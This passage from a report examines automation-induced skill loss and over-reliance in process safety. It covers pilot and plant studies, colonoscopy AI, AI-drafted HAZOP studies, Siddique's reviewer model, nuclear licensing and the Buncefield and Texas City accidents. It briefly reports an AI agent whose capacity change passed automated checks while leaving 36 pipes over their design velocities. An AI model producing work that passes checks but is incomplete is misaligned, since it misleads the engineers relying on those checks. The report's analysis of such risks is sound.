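The first automated plants did not show the full effect of skill loss, because the people monitoring them had previously run plants by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. Calling a supervisor does not help if the supervisor has not practised either. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the greatest spending on training.

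Bainbridge wrote mainly about automatic control, but she also considered computers that give advice. She argued that operators who follow advice respond more slowly than those who work out the actions themselves, and get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". An AI diagnosis aid fits this description well, because the operator still controls the valves but does much less of the thinking.

### Pilots: flying by hand and thinking ahead

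Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade, but research on pilots suggests that mental skills are more at risk. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off.

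The pilots' hand-flying had held up well. As they approached the airport area without either aid, they left their assigned course on one of 48 occasions and their assigned altitude on five. With the autopilot on, they never left the course and left the altitude once, but the difference was not significant. They had more trouble during an aborted landing, when they missed 12 of 32 target speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

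Navigation was much worse. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a chart, a skill none of them practised. All but one could still tune a beacon, so they remembered how to work the equipment. But four never set the final approach course, seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

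The researchers also disabled the system that normally reports instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When an altimeter lagged, five pilots did not compare it with the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

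The tests were demanding because the copilot carried out orders but offered no advice. Casner and colleagues also had no scores from before the pilots moved to automated aircraft, so their results show which skills were weak but not how far each had declined. They describe a 1971 experiment that provides better evidence of decline. After pilots stopped flying for four months, their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their mental skills had deteriorated significantly.

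Pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulation made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but the correlation could also mean that distracted pilots navigated badly during that session.

### Process control after a break

Skills can fade quickly in process control too. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, trained 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. Each student learned one of three versions of the start-up in a two-hour session, then repeated it from memory about two weeks later. The table shows the results for students who had no practice in between.

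| Start-up task | Gas produced after training (litres) | Gas produced two weeks later (litres) | Share of possible mistakes made after training | Share made two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 337 | 83 | 11% | 53% |
| Later steps depend on plant conditions | 396 | 19 | 25% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 27% | 64% |

The comparison exaggerates how much the students forgot, because it uses the best of four attempts after training but only a single attempt two weeks later. The students were also beginners and had no manual in the final test, whereas plant operators would normally have a written procedure. Even so, output fell by at least three-quarters in all three tasks. A half-hour practice session after one week reduced the losses.

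Another experiment, with a much longer break, had a more encouraging result. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, retested 17 people on a simulated spacecraft life-support system after eight months without practice. Overall, they controlled it better than before, and its key readings were outside safe limits 3.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.2 per cent. They misdiagnosed slightly more faults at the first attempt, but the change was not statistically significant.

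Some participants had become slower at diagnosing faults, depending on how they had trained. The ten who had learned a set procedure for each fault took an average of 131 seconds to identify one, compared with 92 seconds before the break. The seven who had learned how the parts of the system affect each other took 113 seconds, compared with 109 before. An extra 40 seconds would matter little while filling a petrol tank but could matter a lot in a fast chemical reaction. The experiment could easily have missed other losses because it tested so few people, and eight of the original 25 participants did not return.

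The two experiments produced different results partly because they tested different skills. The students had to reproduce a long sequence from memory. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, concludes that people lose skill faster at tasks with many steps in a fixed order than at continuous control. Sauer and colleagues tested continuous control and diagnosis, trained people extensively, and gave them a three-minute warm-up before the second test.

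Studies of people who take a complete break may overstate the skill loss of operators who use an AI tool, because these operators still go to work every day. But routine work may not preserve the skills they need in rare situations. *Cognitive Readiness*, a conference talk by Kluge (2016), describes an experiment in which some people ran a simulated plant in normal operation between training and the final test, while others had three weeks away. Neither group practised the start-up during this period. Kluge concluded that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for unusual situations.

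### Doctors before and after AI

More direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. Four Polish centres introduced such a tool in late 2021, and their doctors then used it on some dates and not on others. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined whether the doctors became worse at finding growths without AI after the tool was introduced. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

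The 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a specialist's summary of the study (Zhou, 2025), they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the tool was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

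The main objection is that the study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Zhou points out that it is unclear exactly how patients came to be in the later group, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and other trends over time as possible explanations. The result is harder to dismiss, though, because the later group included more men. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen slightly.

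Three months is also a short time to lose a skill in, especially for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. They may have kept the ability to find adenomas but become less thorough after getting used to a tool that pointed them out. The study cannot distinguish such a change of habit, which might be easier to reverse, from a loss of skill.

A longer Japanese study, also not randomised, covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years and did not find a general decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who already had high detection rates continued to improve when working without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. It therefore remains uncertain whether routine use of AI causes a lasting loss of skill.

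Detection rates may also be a poor measure of how well doctors find the most dangerous growths. In the Polish study, doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, although these were too rare for a precise comparison. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter on the Japanese results, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. The letter suggests that the tool may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Similarly, the total number of faults that plant operators diagnose could be a poor measure of how well they diagnose serious ones, since most faults are minor.

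### Learning with AI from the start

Newcomers who learn with AI may never acquire the skill that the doctors and pilots already had. In a randomised trial published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic gave 52 programmers tasks that required an unfamiliar software library, and allowed only some of the programmers to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI users had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

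Shen and Tamkin assigned people to the groups at random, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the gap. But the trial covered a single short session, and people who use a library for months might catch up. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do better in the quiz than those who simply had it write the code. They chose their own approach, though, so the more curious ones may have learned more in any case.

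The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of programming most like diagnosing a fault in a plant. This is a concern for tools meant to let inexperienced operators run a plant as a veteran would, as Honeywell says of Experion Cognition. A recruit could perform like a veteran for years with such a tool and still lack the skill to run the plant when it fails. The same could happen to engineers who learn to review hazard studies from AI drafts.

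### How a plant loses knowledge

A company can lose knowledge of rare events even when its experienced staff stay. The 2022 review describes a chemical plant that flooded during Hurricane Harvey in 2017. Operators could not keep unstable material cool enough, and it decomposed and caught fire, endangering people up to 1.5 miles away. The site had flooded severely before, but none of the experienced operators remembered how bad it had been. Automation did not cause this lapse.

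Crews can also lose skills as a team. The review describes research in which team performance declined more than the loss of individual skills could explain, because people had become worse at coordinating and at maintaining a shared understanding of the situation. If an AI tool gives each operator a diagnosis, the crew may have less reason to talk faults through together and so get less practice at it.

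### Which skills a plant can afford to lose

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Engineers once multiplied with slide rules and logarithm tables. Few people can still do this, but plants are not noticeably less safe as a result. Calculators are faster and more accurate, and an engineer whose calculator breaks can borrow another.

But a slide rule gives only the digits of an answer, so its user has to work out where the decimal point goes. An engineer who used one had to know that a tank 30 metres across and 12 metres high holds about 8,500 cubic metres, not 850 or 85,000. Calculators replaced the slide rule, but engineers still need this rough estimate to notice a mistyped figure. The pilots' results are similar. An airline might safely do without radio-beacon navigation, but its pilots still need to know where they are and what comes next. Before a company abandons an old method, it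 should therefore ask what other skills its staff practise by using it.

Some emergencies require little human skill. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping the plant is simple and cheap. Failures that develop within seconds also need an automatic response, because people could not work out what to do in time. She says a plant should not be built if no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People matter most in slower upsets, especially where stopping the process is difficult or dangerous.

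Written procedures can make up for some forgetting in those cases. Kluge distinguishes rare but predictable tasks, such as a start-up, from ambiguous events that threaten the plant and leave little time to respond. An operator who has forgotten the order of a start-up can read it. But no procedure covers every combination of faults, so in an ambiguous event operators have to notice conflicting readings, decide which instrument to trust and predict how the process will develop. Many of the pilots struggled with similar tasks, and an AI diagnosis aid takes these tasks over from operators.

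Operators need the same skills to check the tool's diagnoses, so deskilling lowers the chance that a check finds an error (d in the checking rule). An operator may verify every diagnosis as instructed and still become less likely each year to find the errors.

### What researchers have measured in plants

Applying these findings to plant operators who use AI requires some inference. The published account of the Port Arthur refinery pilot does not cover whether operators could still spot trouble without the tool. The formaldehyde plant experiment did not test whether using an AI aid for months changed what people could do without it. The studies by Frank and Kluge and by Sauer and colleagues measured skills after a break from practice, not after a period of working with AI.

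A company could measure the effect directly when it introduces a tool. Before the introduction, operators would diagnose a set of simulated faults without help. They would repeat the test, still without help, after six and twelve months, with different but equally difficult faults. Crews due to receive the tool later would take the same tests. If only the crews with the tool got worse, the tool would be the likely cause. Recruits would need a separate comparison because those who have never learned to diagnose faults have no meaningful earlier score.

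## Hazard analyses and safety documents drafted by AI

An engineer reviewing a hazard study usually has much more time than an operator responding to an alarm, but a mistake in the study can do harm for much longer. Designers choose alarms, relief valves and shutdown systems to deal with the hazards listed in the study, so a plant may run for decades with no barrier against a hazard that the study missed. Language models can now draft such a study in minutes, so people who once identified the hazards themselves may instead spend their time correcting a list the model drafted.

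### Wrong entries and missing hazards

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team divides the plant into sections called nodes and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to the flow, level or pressure in each one. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards for every deviation, such as "no flow". Process safety consultant Trish Kerin said on a podcast from the trade magazine Chemical Processing that HAZOPs take a long time because operators, maintenance staff and engineers have to work through each node together.

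Suppose a language model drafts these rows for a petrol tank that a ship is filling:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Inlet valve closed | Pressure rises in the pipe from the ship | Relief valve on the pipe |
| More flow | Ship pumps faster than agreed | Tank fills sooner than expected | Radio contact with the ship |
| Less flow | Strainer partly blocked | Filling takes longer | Hourly level readings |
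| More level | Level gauge sticks | Tank overflows and a vapour cloud forms | High-level alarm that reads the same gauge |

The last row contains a mistake, because an alarm that reads a stuck gauge will not sound. A reviewer can find this mistake by tracing the alarm on the plant's piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every pipe, valve and instrument.

The draft also leaves out a hazard. If the ship is filling two tanks and someone closes the valve to the other tank, the whole flow goes into this one. Nothing in the table shows that this hazard is missing, because every cell has an entry and the entry for "more flow" is correct but incomplete.

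The guide words give some protection against omissions. A reviewer who knows them will notice a missing row for reverse flow, but no list shows how many causes the draft should include for "more flow".

A reviewer may therefore be good at correcting the entries in a draft but bad at noticing which hazards are missing. If a draft has ten wrong entries and ten missing hazards, a reviewer might find eight of the wrong entries but only one of the missing hazards. The nine changes would make the draft look carefully checked, but it would still omit nine hazards.

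Kerin worries that a team will take a filled-in worksheet as the answer and move on. She suggests that the team work through each node themselves before looking at the AI's version.

AI can also help a team look for more hazards. On the same podcast David Jamieson, founder of the engineering company Salus, described a tool from 2023 that listed likely questions about a node and the ten most relevant accidents in an industry database. It could also fill in the worksheet, but he prefers software that prompts the team with open questions, such as whether an offshore well contains hydrogen sulphide. He sells such software, so he has an interest in promoting it, but the distinction is useful because a team given a completed row may think they already have the answer and not look for it themselves.

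### Early tests, 2023 to 2025

Many early tests of language models used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Analysts ask whether each command, such as "open the feed valve", could cause harm if a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios that could cause them. This amount of work makes automation appealing.

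The first results were modest. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, had two analysts judge a language model's answers about a simple water heater. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that fewer than half of the answers were correct, and Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that 64 per cent contained something useful.

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse the safety of a car's emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention. In the 2025 journal version, they also saw potential for it to outperform human experts if people carefully designed how it was used.

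In 2024 Charalampidou and colleagues tested GPT-4, a 2023 model. According to Siddique, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands it proposed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in stand-alone analyses by both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In a benchmark published in 2026, Ioannis Dokas found that the quality of the models' work varied a good deal between hazard categories.

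In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave one plant diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini, and compared the models' HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid.

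GPT-4o dates from 2024, and all these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The gap between Lee and colleagues' two measures is still a warning, because it means a worksheet can closely resemble an expert's and be mostly wrong.

Most of the tests measured what share of the model's entries were correct. The share of real hazards that the model missed is much harder to measure, because doing so requires a complete list of the hazards. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate coverage for a portable water plant, but experts can compare a draft only with the hazards they know about.

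### What newer models can do

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of 2026 models on hazard analysis in the car industry. They collected 3,000 analyses by certified safety engineers and tested nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. Every case concerned a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. The model had to describe the hazard, then rate how common the situation is, how badly it could hurt people and how easily they could avoid harm. A fixed table turns these ratings into a safety class, from "QM", where ordinary quality management is enough, to D, the strictest.

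With worked examples in the prompt, all nine models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for listing who was at risk. But the best score for explaining how the danger arose in the particular scenario was only 0.20. The models' hazard narratives may read as plausible, as Wu and colleagues describe them, but this score suggests that many did not match the experts' reasoning.

The models also struggled to rate the risk. GPT-5.5 chose the right safety class in 41.5 per cent of cases. It had the best score of any model, 0.26 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight. A few simple rules with no AI scored 0.17 on the same measure, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

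Some of the mistakes would have removed protection. The models assigned QM in 14.9 per cent of the cases that the experts had placed in class A, B or C, and in 41.0 per cent when the prompt required written reasoning first. A reviewer might find the ratings more convincing when they came with reasoning.

Wu and colleagues found that the models often left out details that affect the risk, such as a slippery road or poor visibility. In one example, the experts described a car accelerating downhill towards a vehicle 33 metres ahead, but the model mentioned neither the slope nor the distance. The printed scenario gives the distance but not the slope, so the omission may be partly the test's fault. The results cover only one malfunction in cars, and many of the ratings depend on what a driver can do, so the scores may not apply to a chemical plant.

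*ChemE-as-Code* (Schweidtmann, 2026) describes a more relevant case, in which AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced a preliminary design for an ammonia plant. The HAZOP portion of the work cost about 12 dollars in computing fees. In one row of the HAZOP worksheet, the agents considered a failure of the furnace's temperature controller. They gave no credit to the high-temperature alarm in the same control loop and proposed an independent trip. The petrol tank draft got this point wrong. However, one good row is little evidence that the rest of the worksheet is sound, and no HAZOP team or independent engineer has reviewed it.

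A second set of agents reviewed the first set's work throughout the design. They recorded 93 findings, including real engineering defects, and sent work back 13 times. But both sets ran on the same model, so the reviewers may have missed the same errors as the agents they were checking.

Schweidtmann also tested the software rules that check the design files for errors. The rules caught all 19 faults that he had planted with them in mind. A separate agent that could not see the rules then wrote 12 more faults, and the rules identified only four. For five others, including a relief valve set to open above its vessel's design pressure, the rules reported only that something had changed. They missed the remaining three, including a valve that would now fail open.

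In another test, an agent raised the plant's capacity by 20 per cent. The checks found no errors, although the agent had not resized the equipment and 36 pipes exceeded their design velocities. The agent reported this itself. Schweidtmann warns that an engineer who assumed the design was complete because it passed the checks would be misled. These tests involved fixed rules and do not show how many faults a human reviewer would find.

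Software can prevent some omissions by design. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of failure. The AI model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. But the model also writes the list of controllers and commands. If it omits the person who can close the valve to the second petrol tank, the tool creates no slots for that person's actions.

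Stronger models seem to omit less. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design and checked the result for 29 safety principles. A pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 26, and a weaker pair recovered 15. The scoring relied on word matching, so it is only a rough measure of the models' understanding.

Reviewing a draft can take far longer than generating it. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe a system that produces about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. A team that spent five minutes on each row would need nearly 17 hours to review them, plus time to look for anything the draft had missed. Liang and Sin want to free engineers for critical review, but a company might also use the time saved to shorten the study.

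### Siddique's model of the reviewer's search

Siddique, an independent researcher in Canada, tries to calculate what happens when people review an AI draft. The paper's central idea is the "competence shadow", a narrowing of the reviewer's own thinking. It has four causes, and Siddique assumes a value for each:

- **Framing:** reviewers mostly think of hazards similar to those in the draft, which leaves 80 per cent of the possibilities within reach.
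- **Attention:** they spend 70 per cent of their effort verifying the draft and only 30 per cent looking for other hazards.
- **Confidence:** they keep only 70 per cent of the hazards they find themselves, because they doubt a finding that the AI didn't make.
- **Time:** managers see how quickly the draft arrived and cut the time for the analysis to 60 per cent.

Let A be the share of all hazards that the AI finds, and m the chance that the reviewer finds a hazard missing from the draft. The share found by the two together is

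Q = A + (1 − A) × m

Siddique assumes that the AI finds 65 per cent of hazards and that an analyst working alone finds 85 per cent. Multiplying the factors for the four causes by the analyst's 0.85 gives the share of the hazards missed by the AI that the analyst finds, m = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.086. Together, the analyst and AI find 68 per cent of hazards (0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68), fewer than the analyst would find alone.

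The paper compares this with three other ways to divide the work:

| Arrangement | How it works | Share of hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts first | One analyst reviews the AI's draft | 0.68 |
| Independent work | The AI and three analysts work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results | 0.88 |
| AI for routine tasks | Analysts find the hazards, and the AI formats and cross-references the documents | 0.84 |
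| Analyst first | One analyst finishes an analysis, and the AI then looks for gaps | 0.90 |

In the "analyst first" arrangement, the analyst still finds 85 per cent because no draft exists yet to influence the search. The AI then looks for the remaining 15 per cent. Siddique assumes that the AI loses 30 per cent of its ability because it follows the analyst's way of dividing up the problem, and that the analyst accepts 70 per cent of its suggestions. This adds 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or about 0.05.

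### How far to trust the model

Siddique chose the values to illustrate the theory and measured none of them in safety engineering. The four causes are plausible, and the paper links them to research on automation bias and anchoring, but the size of the loss is an assumption. The attention value matters most, and it is based on the assumption that a reviewer who makes 30 per cent of the effort finds 30 per cent as many hazards. People often find the easiest hazards first, so the real loss could be smaller.

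The paper also contains an error that makes drafting with AI look safer than its model implies. Siddique gives 0.74 as the share of hazards the AI must find for the "AI drafts first" arrangement to match a lone analyst, but the paper's own formula and values give about 0.84.

The comparison with a lone analyst is also not entirely fair, because the reviewer of the AI draft has 40 per cent less time. On the same short schedule, the lone analyst would score 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 in the model, so the AI draft would help. With full time for both, the AI draft scores 0.70 and the lone analyst 0.85. The "analyst first" score of 0.90 also assumes full time, and the same 40 per cent cut reduces it to 0.67, slightly below the result for an AI draft. In this model, cutting the analyst's time can therefore do as much harm as showing the AI's work too early.

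The "independent work" figure is a poor measure of the value of AI, because it includes the work of three analysts. By the same formula, those three would find about 88 per cent of hazards without any AI, so the AI adds less than a fifth of a percentage point. One analyst and an AI working separately would score 0.84, about the same as the analyst alone. Independent work still scores higher in the model than review of a draft, since three people who reviewed an AI draft would score only 0.73.

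A better AI reverses the main result. If the AI finds 95 per cent of hazards, then 95 per cent are found when it drafts first, 92 per cent when the analyst goes first and 85 per cent when the analyst works alone. Siddique's claim that the division of work matters more than the tool's ability therefore holds only while the AI is weaker than the analyst, or not much stronger.

Even then, finding a higher share of hazards may not make a plant safer. The model counts every hazard equally. An AI trained on thousands of published studies might list every common hazard and miss one caused by an unusual pipe connection at the site being studied. The reviewer, with m at 0.086, would probably miss it too.

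The dispute is about what share of the hazards missed by the AI a reviewer would find, which researchers could measure. For a reviewed AI draft to match the lone analyst in Siddique's example, the reviewer would have to find 57 per cent of the missed hazards, but Siddique assumes about 9 per cent. If the AI found 80 per cent of all hazards, the reviewer would need to find only 25 per cent of the rest.

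*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) also argues for measuring people and AI together, by how often at least one of them detects a hazard and how often both make the same mistake. If an engineer misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI misses 30 per cent, together they will miss only 6 per cent if their errors are independent, but 30 per cent if the engineer stops looking beyond the AI's draft. If the engineer still searches, an AI with a mediocre score could therefore add more than a much better one that repeats the engineer's own mistakes.

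### The missing experiment

Controlled studies of safety engineers could settle much of this, but they seem not to have been done yet. Siddique calls for experiments that compare the four arrangements, and Schweidtmann is preparing controlled studies of HAZOP and other design tasks. The nearest evidence that Siddique cites comes from a field experiment with 758 management consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it did 19 percentage points worse than those who did not. This shows that AI can lower the quality of professional work, but the consultants were not searching for hazards.

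A useful experiment would use plants with long records of accidents and near misses, so that researchers could look for hazards beyond those an expert panel can list. They would randomly assign engineers to review an AI draft, to analyse the plant before seeing the draft, or to work without AI. Every engineer would need the same total time, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the draft from the effect of a shorter schedule.

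The main result would be the share of serious hazards that each group missed. To estimate m, the researchers would also count how many of the draft's omitted hazards the reviewers found. They would need to repeat the experiment as models improve, but m depends partly on how people behave, so it may change more slowly than a model's benchmark score.

### Nuclear documents and the dispute over them

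The nuclear industry has so far used AI more to handle documents than to find hazards. Atomic Canyon's assistant searches plant records, and the tool in the US Energy Department's test turned an existing safety analysis into a licence application in a day. In Siddique's model, these are mostly routine tasks, and giving them to AI does little harm as long as people still do the analysis.

Whoever summarises a safety analysis decides which assumptions to repeat and which to leave out. A summary that omits the temperature range of a test could make a valve look suitable for temperatures at which nobody has tested it. In Siddique's model, which includes such slips, the share of hazards found falls from 84 to 79 per cent if the chance of a slip rises from 3 to 15 per cent and each slip affects half of the safety issues.

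The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which reviews safety documents, has its own AI tools. Its chatbot, SimplifAI, has the agency's mission and principles of good regulation built into every query. FedScoop reports that using it is optional and that officials see it as an aid to experts who bring their own knowledge. The agency has also tested models from OpenAI and Google, but only on public data.

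The agency's inventory of AI uses has four entries, while the US health department's has nearly 450. Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, explained that the agency had grouped many uses together. Her caution about moving too fast is reassuring, but outsiders can learn little from such broad entries and cannot tell how close any of the uses comes to a technical safety judgement.

The industry has a good case for some of these tools. Nuclear submissions are so long that a reviewer can struggle to take in all of one, and software can search the whole text in the same way every time. It can also find certain omissions, such as a missing subject that a regulation requires the application to cover. It is much less likely to help with a hazard that no regulation or earlier document mentions.

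Heidy Khlaaf and Sofia Guerra, who both work on software safety, have criticised plans to speed up nuclear licensing with generative AI. They argue that licensing is how engineers and regulators work out whether a plant is safe, and that the documents only record that work. On this view, using AI to produce the documents faster would save time without doing the work that makes a plant safe.

David Jamieson makes a similar point about risk assessments in the process industries. He compares them with a student's dissertation, which may be no use to anyone afterwards but teaches the student a lot. An engineer who spends a week tracing the causes of an overflow also learns how the tank works, and may remember it when something unexpected happens.

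The criticism is stronger for some tasks than for others. An engineer probably learns little from copying valve numbers into a standard form. But the weeks that people normally spend on an application like the one in the Energy Department's test may include a last careful reading of the safety analysis. If that reading finds mistakes, drafting the application with AI in a day removes a safety check that nobody had formally listed. A company could test this by planting errors in a safety analysis and comparing how many of them people catch when writing the application themselves and when reviewing an AI version.

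### Over-reliance in slow review

Most experiments on automation bias give people seconds or minutes to decide, but a nuclear licence review can last months or years. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research organisation in Washington, expects the slower pace to reduce some risks. Reviewers are under less pressure to take the first plausible answer. Several people examine the same evidence, and each has to justify their conclusions in writing. These protections weaken if the written justification only repeats what the AI produced.

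Slow review may also create risks that a short experiment would not reveal. Stein describes habituation, in which reviewers who have used a reliable tool for months or years begin to treat a lack of warnings from it as evidence that nothing is wrong. Long technical submissions make this more tempting because they take so much work to check by hand.

Stein acknowledges that direct evidence of habituation is scarce, because regulators have only begun to use AI in their reviews. The process-control experiments by Manzey's laboratory were too short to test for it, so Stein's warning is reasonable but not yet confirmed.

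Stein also warns that responsibility can become diffused, with each reviewer assuming that someone else has checked the AI's work. If three reviewers each independently find 50 per cent of the errors, together they find about 88 per cent. If they rely on each other and each finds only 10 per cent, together they find about 27 per cent, well below the 50 per cent that one careful reviewer would find alone.

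Experimental support for this is limited. Stein cites evidence that teams did no better than individuals, but in Skitka's experiment with pairs, the second person was not a dedicated checker. Stein also cites research in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while following a procedure did not protect against errors in the same way. This is a reason to name the person responsible for each judgement, though being named does not guarantee that the person feels responsible.

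Stein recommends detecting a decline by recording how often reviewers accept or change the AI's findings, and how many deliberately inserted errors they catch. These errors should include omissions as well as wrong statements. A regulator could remove a known hazard from an AI draft and see whether any reviewer notices.

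## Misplaced trust and distrust in past accidents

Accident investigators, unlike researchers who plant errors in experiments, have to work out afterwards which evidence contradicted the tool. They rely on damaged instruments, computer logs and the memories of people who may be facing dismissal or prosecution. But their reports show how trained staff behaved in real danger. Four well-documented accidents, all involving conventional instruments and automation rather than AI, show how hard it can be to tell over-reliance from other failures.

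### Buncefield: a gauge that often stuck

On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing by pipeline into tank 912 at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England. According to *Buncefield*, a report by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environmental regulators), the level reading in the control room froze at 3.05 am the next day while the tank went on filling. Three alarms used the same gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Nobody at the depot or the firm that installed the switch knew this, and the padlock was missing. The tank overflowed at about 5.37 am, and the explosion just after 6 am injured more than 40 people.

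For two and a half hours, the screen showed a constant level in tank 912 while the tank was receiving petrol. The pipeline's flow rate was 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase to 900. At the lower rate, the tank would have taken in about 1.4 million litres in that time, nearly a quarter of its capacity, if nobody was drawing petrol off. But the supervisors had no separate display of the pipeline's flow, and nobody told them when it increased. They could fully view only one tank at a time, and the window for tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack.

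The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and the supervisors did not fully trust it. They sometimes set an alarm clock to remind them that a tank was nearly full, and one had asked for a second high-level switch. But they relied on the gauge's alarms to know when to act. This was over-reliance, given how often the gauge stuck, though they had few other ways to check the level. Their reliance on the switch was more reasonable, because contractors tested it periodically and the supervisors did not know that a test could leave it disabled.

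Poor maintenance and management explain more of this accident than the supervisors' trust does. Contractors repeatedly freed the gauge without finding out why it stuck. The gauging software could also warn when a tank's actual movement differed from its expected movement, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that staff had apparently not set this up correctly for tank 912. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week. HSE's *Buncefield response* records that the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

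### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a tower that separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. It was 52 metres tall, but its level instrument covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the instrument's readings with the true levels, which investigators worked out afterwards:

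| Time | Reading (share of the instrument's range) | Level shown | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.16 am | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11.50 am | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12.42 pm | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1.04 pm | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

Ten minutes after the last of these readings, liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe leading to the relief valves. The valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack. The explosion at 1.20 pm killed 15 people and injured 180.

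The operator at the control board believed the falling reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up. A second high-level alarm had not sounded, which he took as confirmation. That alarm had failed during the night, when the previous shift filled the tower past the level that should have set it off. Nobody noticed, partly because the staff did not know what that level was. Workers outside could not check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for several years.

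The operator did have some contrary evidence. He knew he had closed the valve that lets heavy liquid out of the tower. The control system showed 20,000 barrels a day flowing in and, wrongly, 4,100 flowing out. Even on those figures, about 105 cubic metres an hour was building up in the unit. But the two flows appeared on separate screens, and the start-up procedure had no step for comparing them. When the pressure rose at 12.41 pm, the crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier start-ups.

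The crew had also deliberately filled the tower above the level in the procedure, because operators had learned to guard against too little liquid, which could damage the furnace. In 15 of the 19 start-ups over five years, including this one, the level went beyond the instrument's range. The earlier incidents had not ended in disaster, and managers had not investigated them. This resembles the learned carelessness in Parasuraman and Manzey's model, except that the operators were taking care to avoid a known danger.

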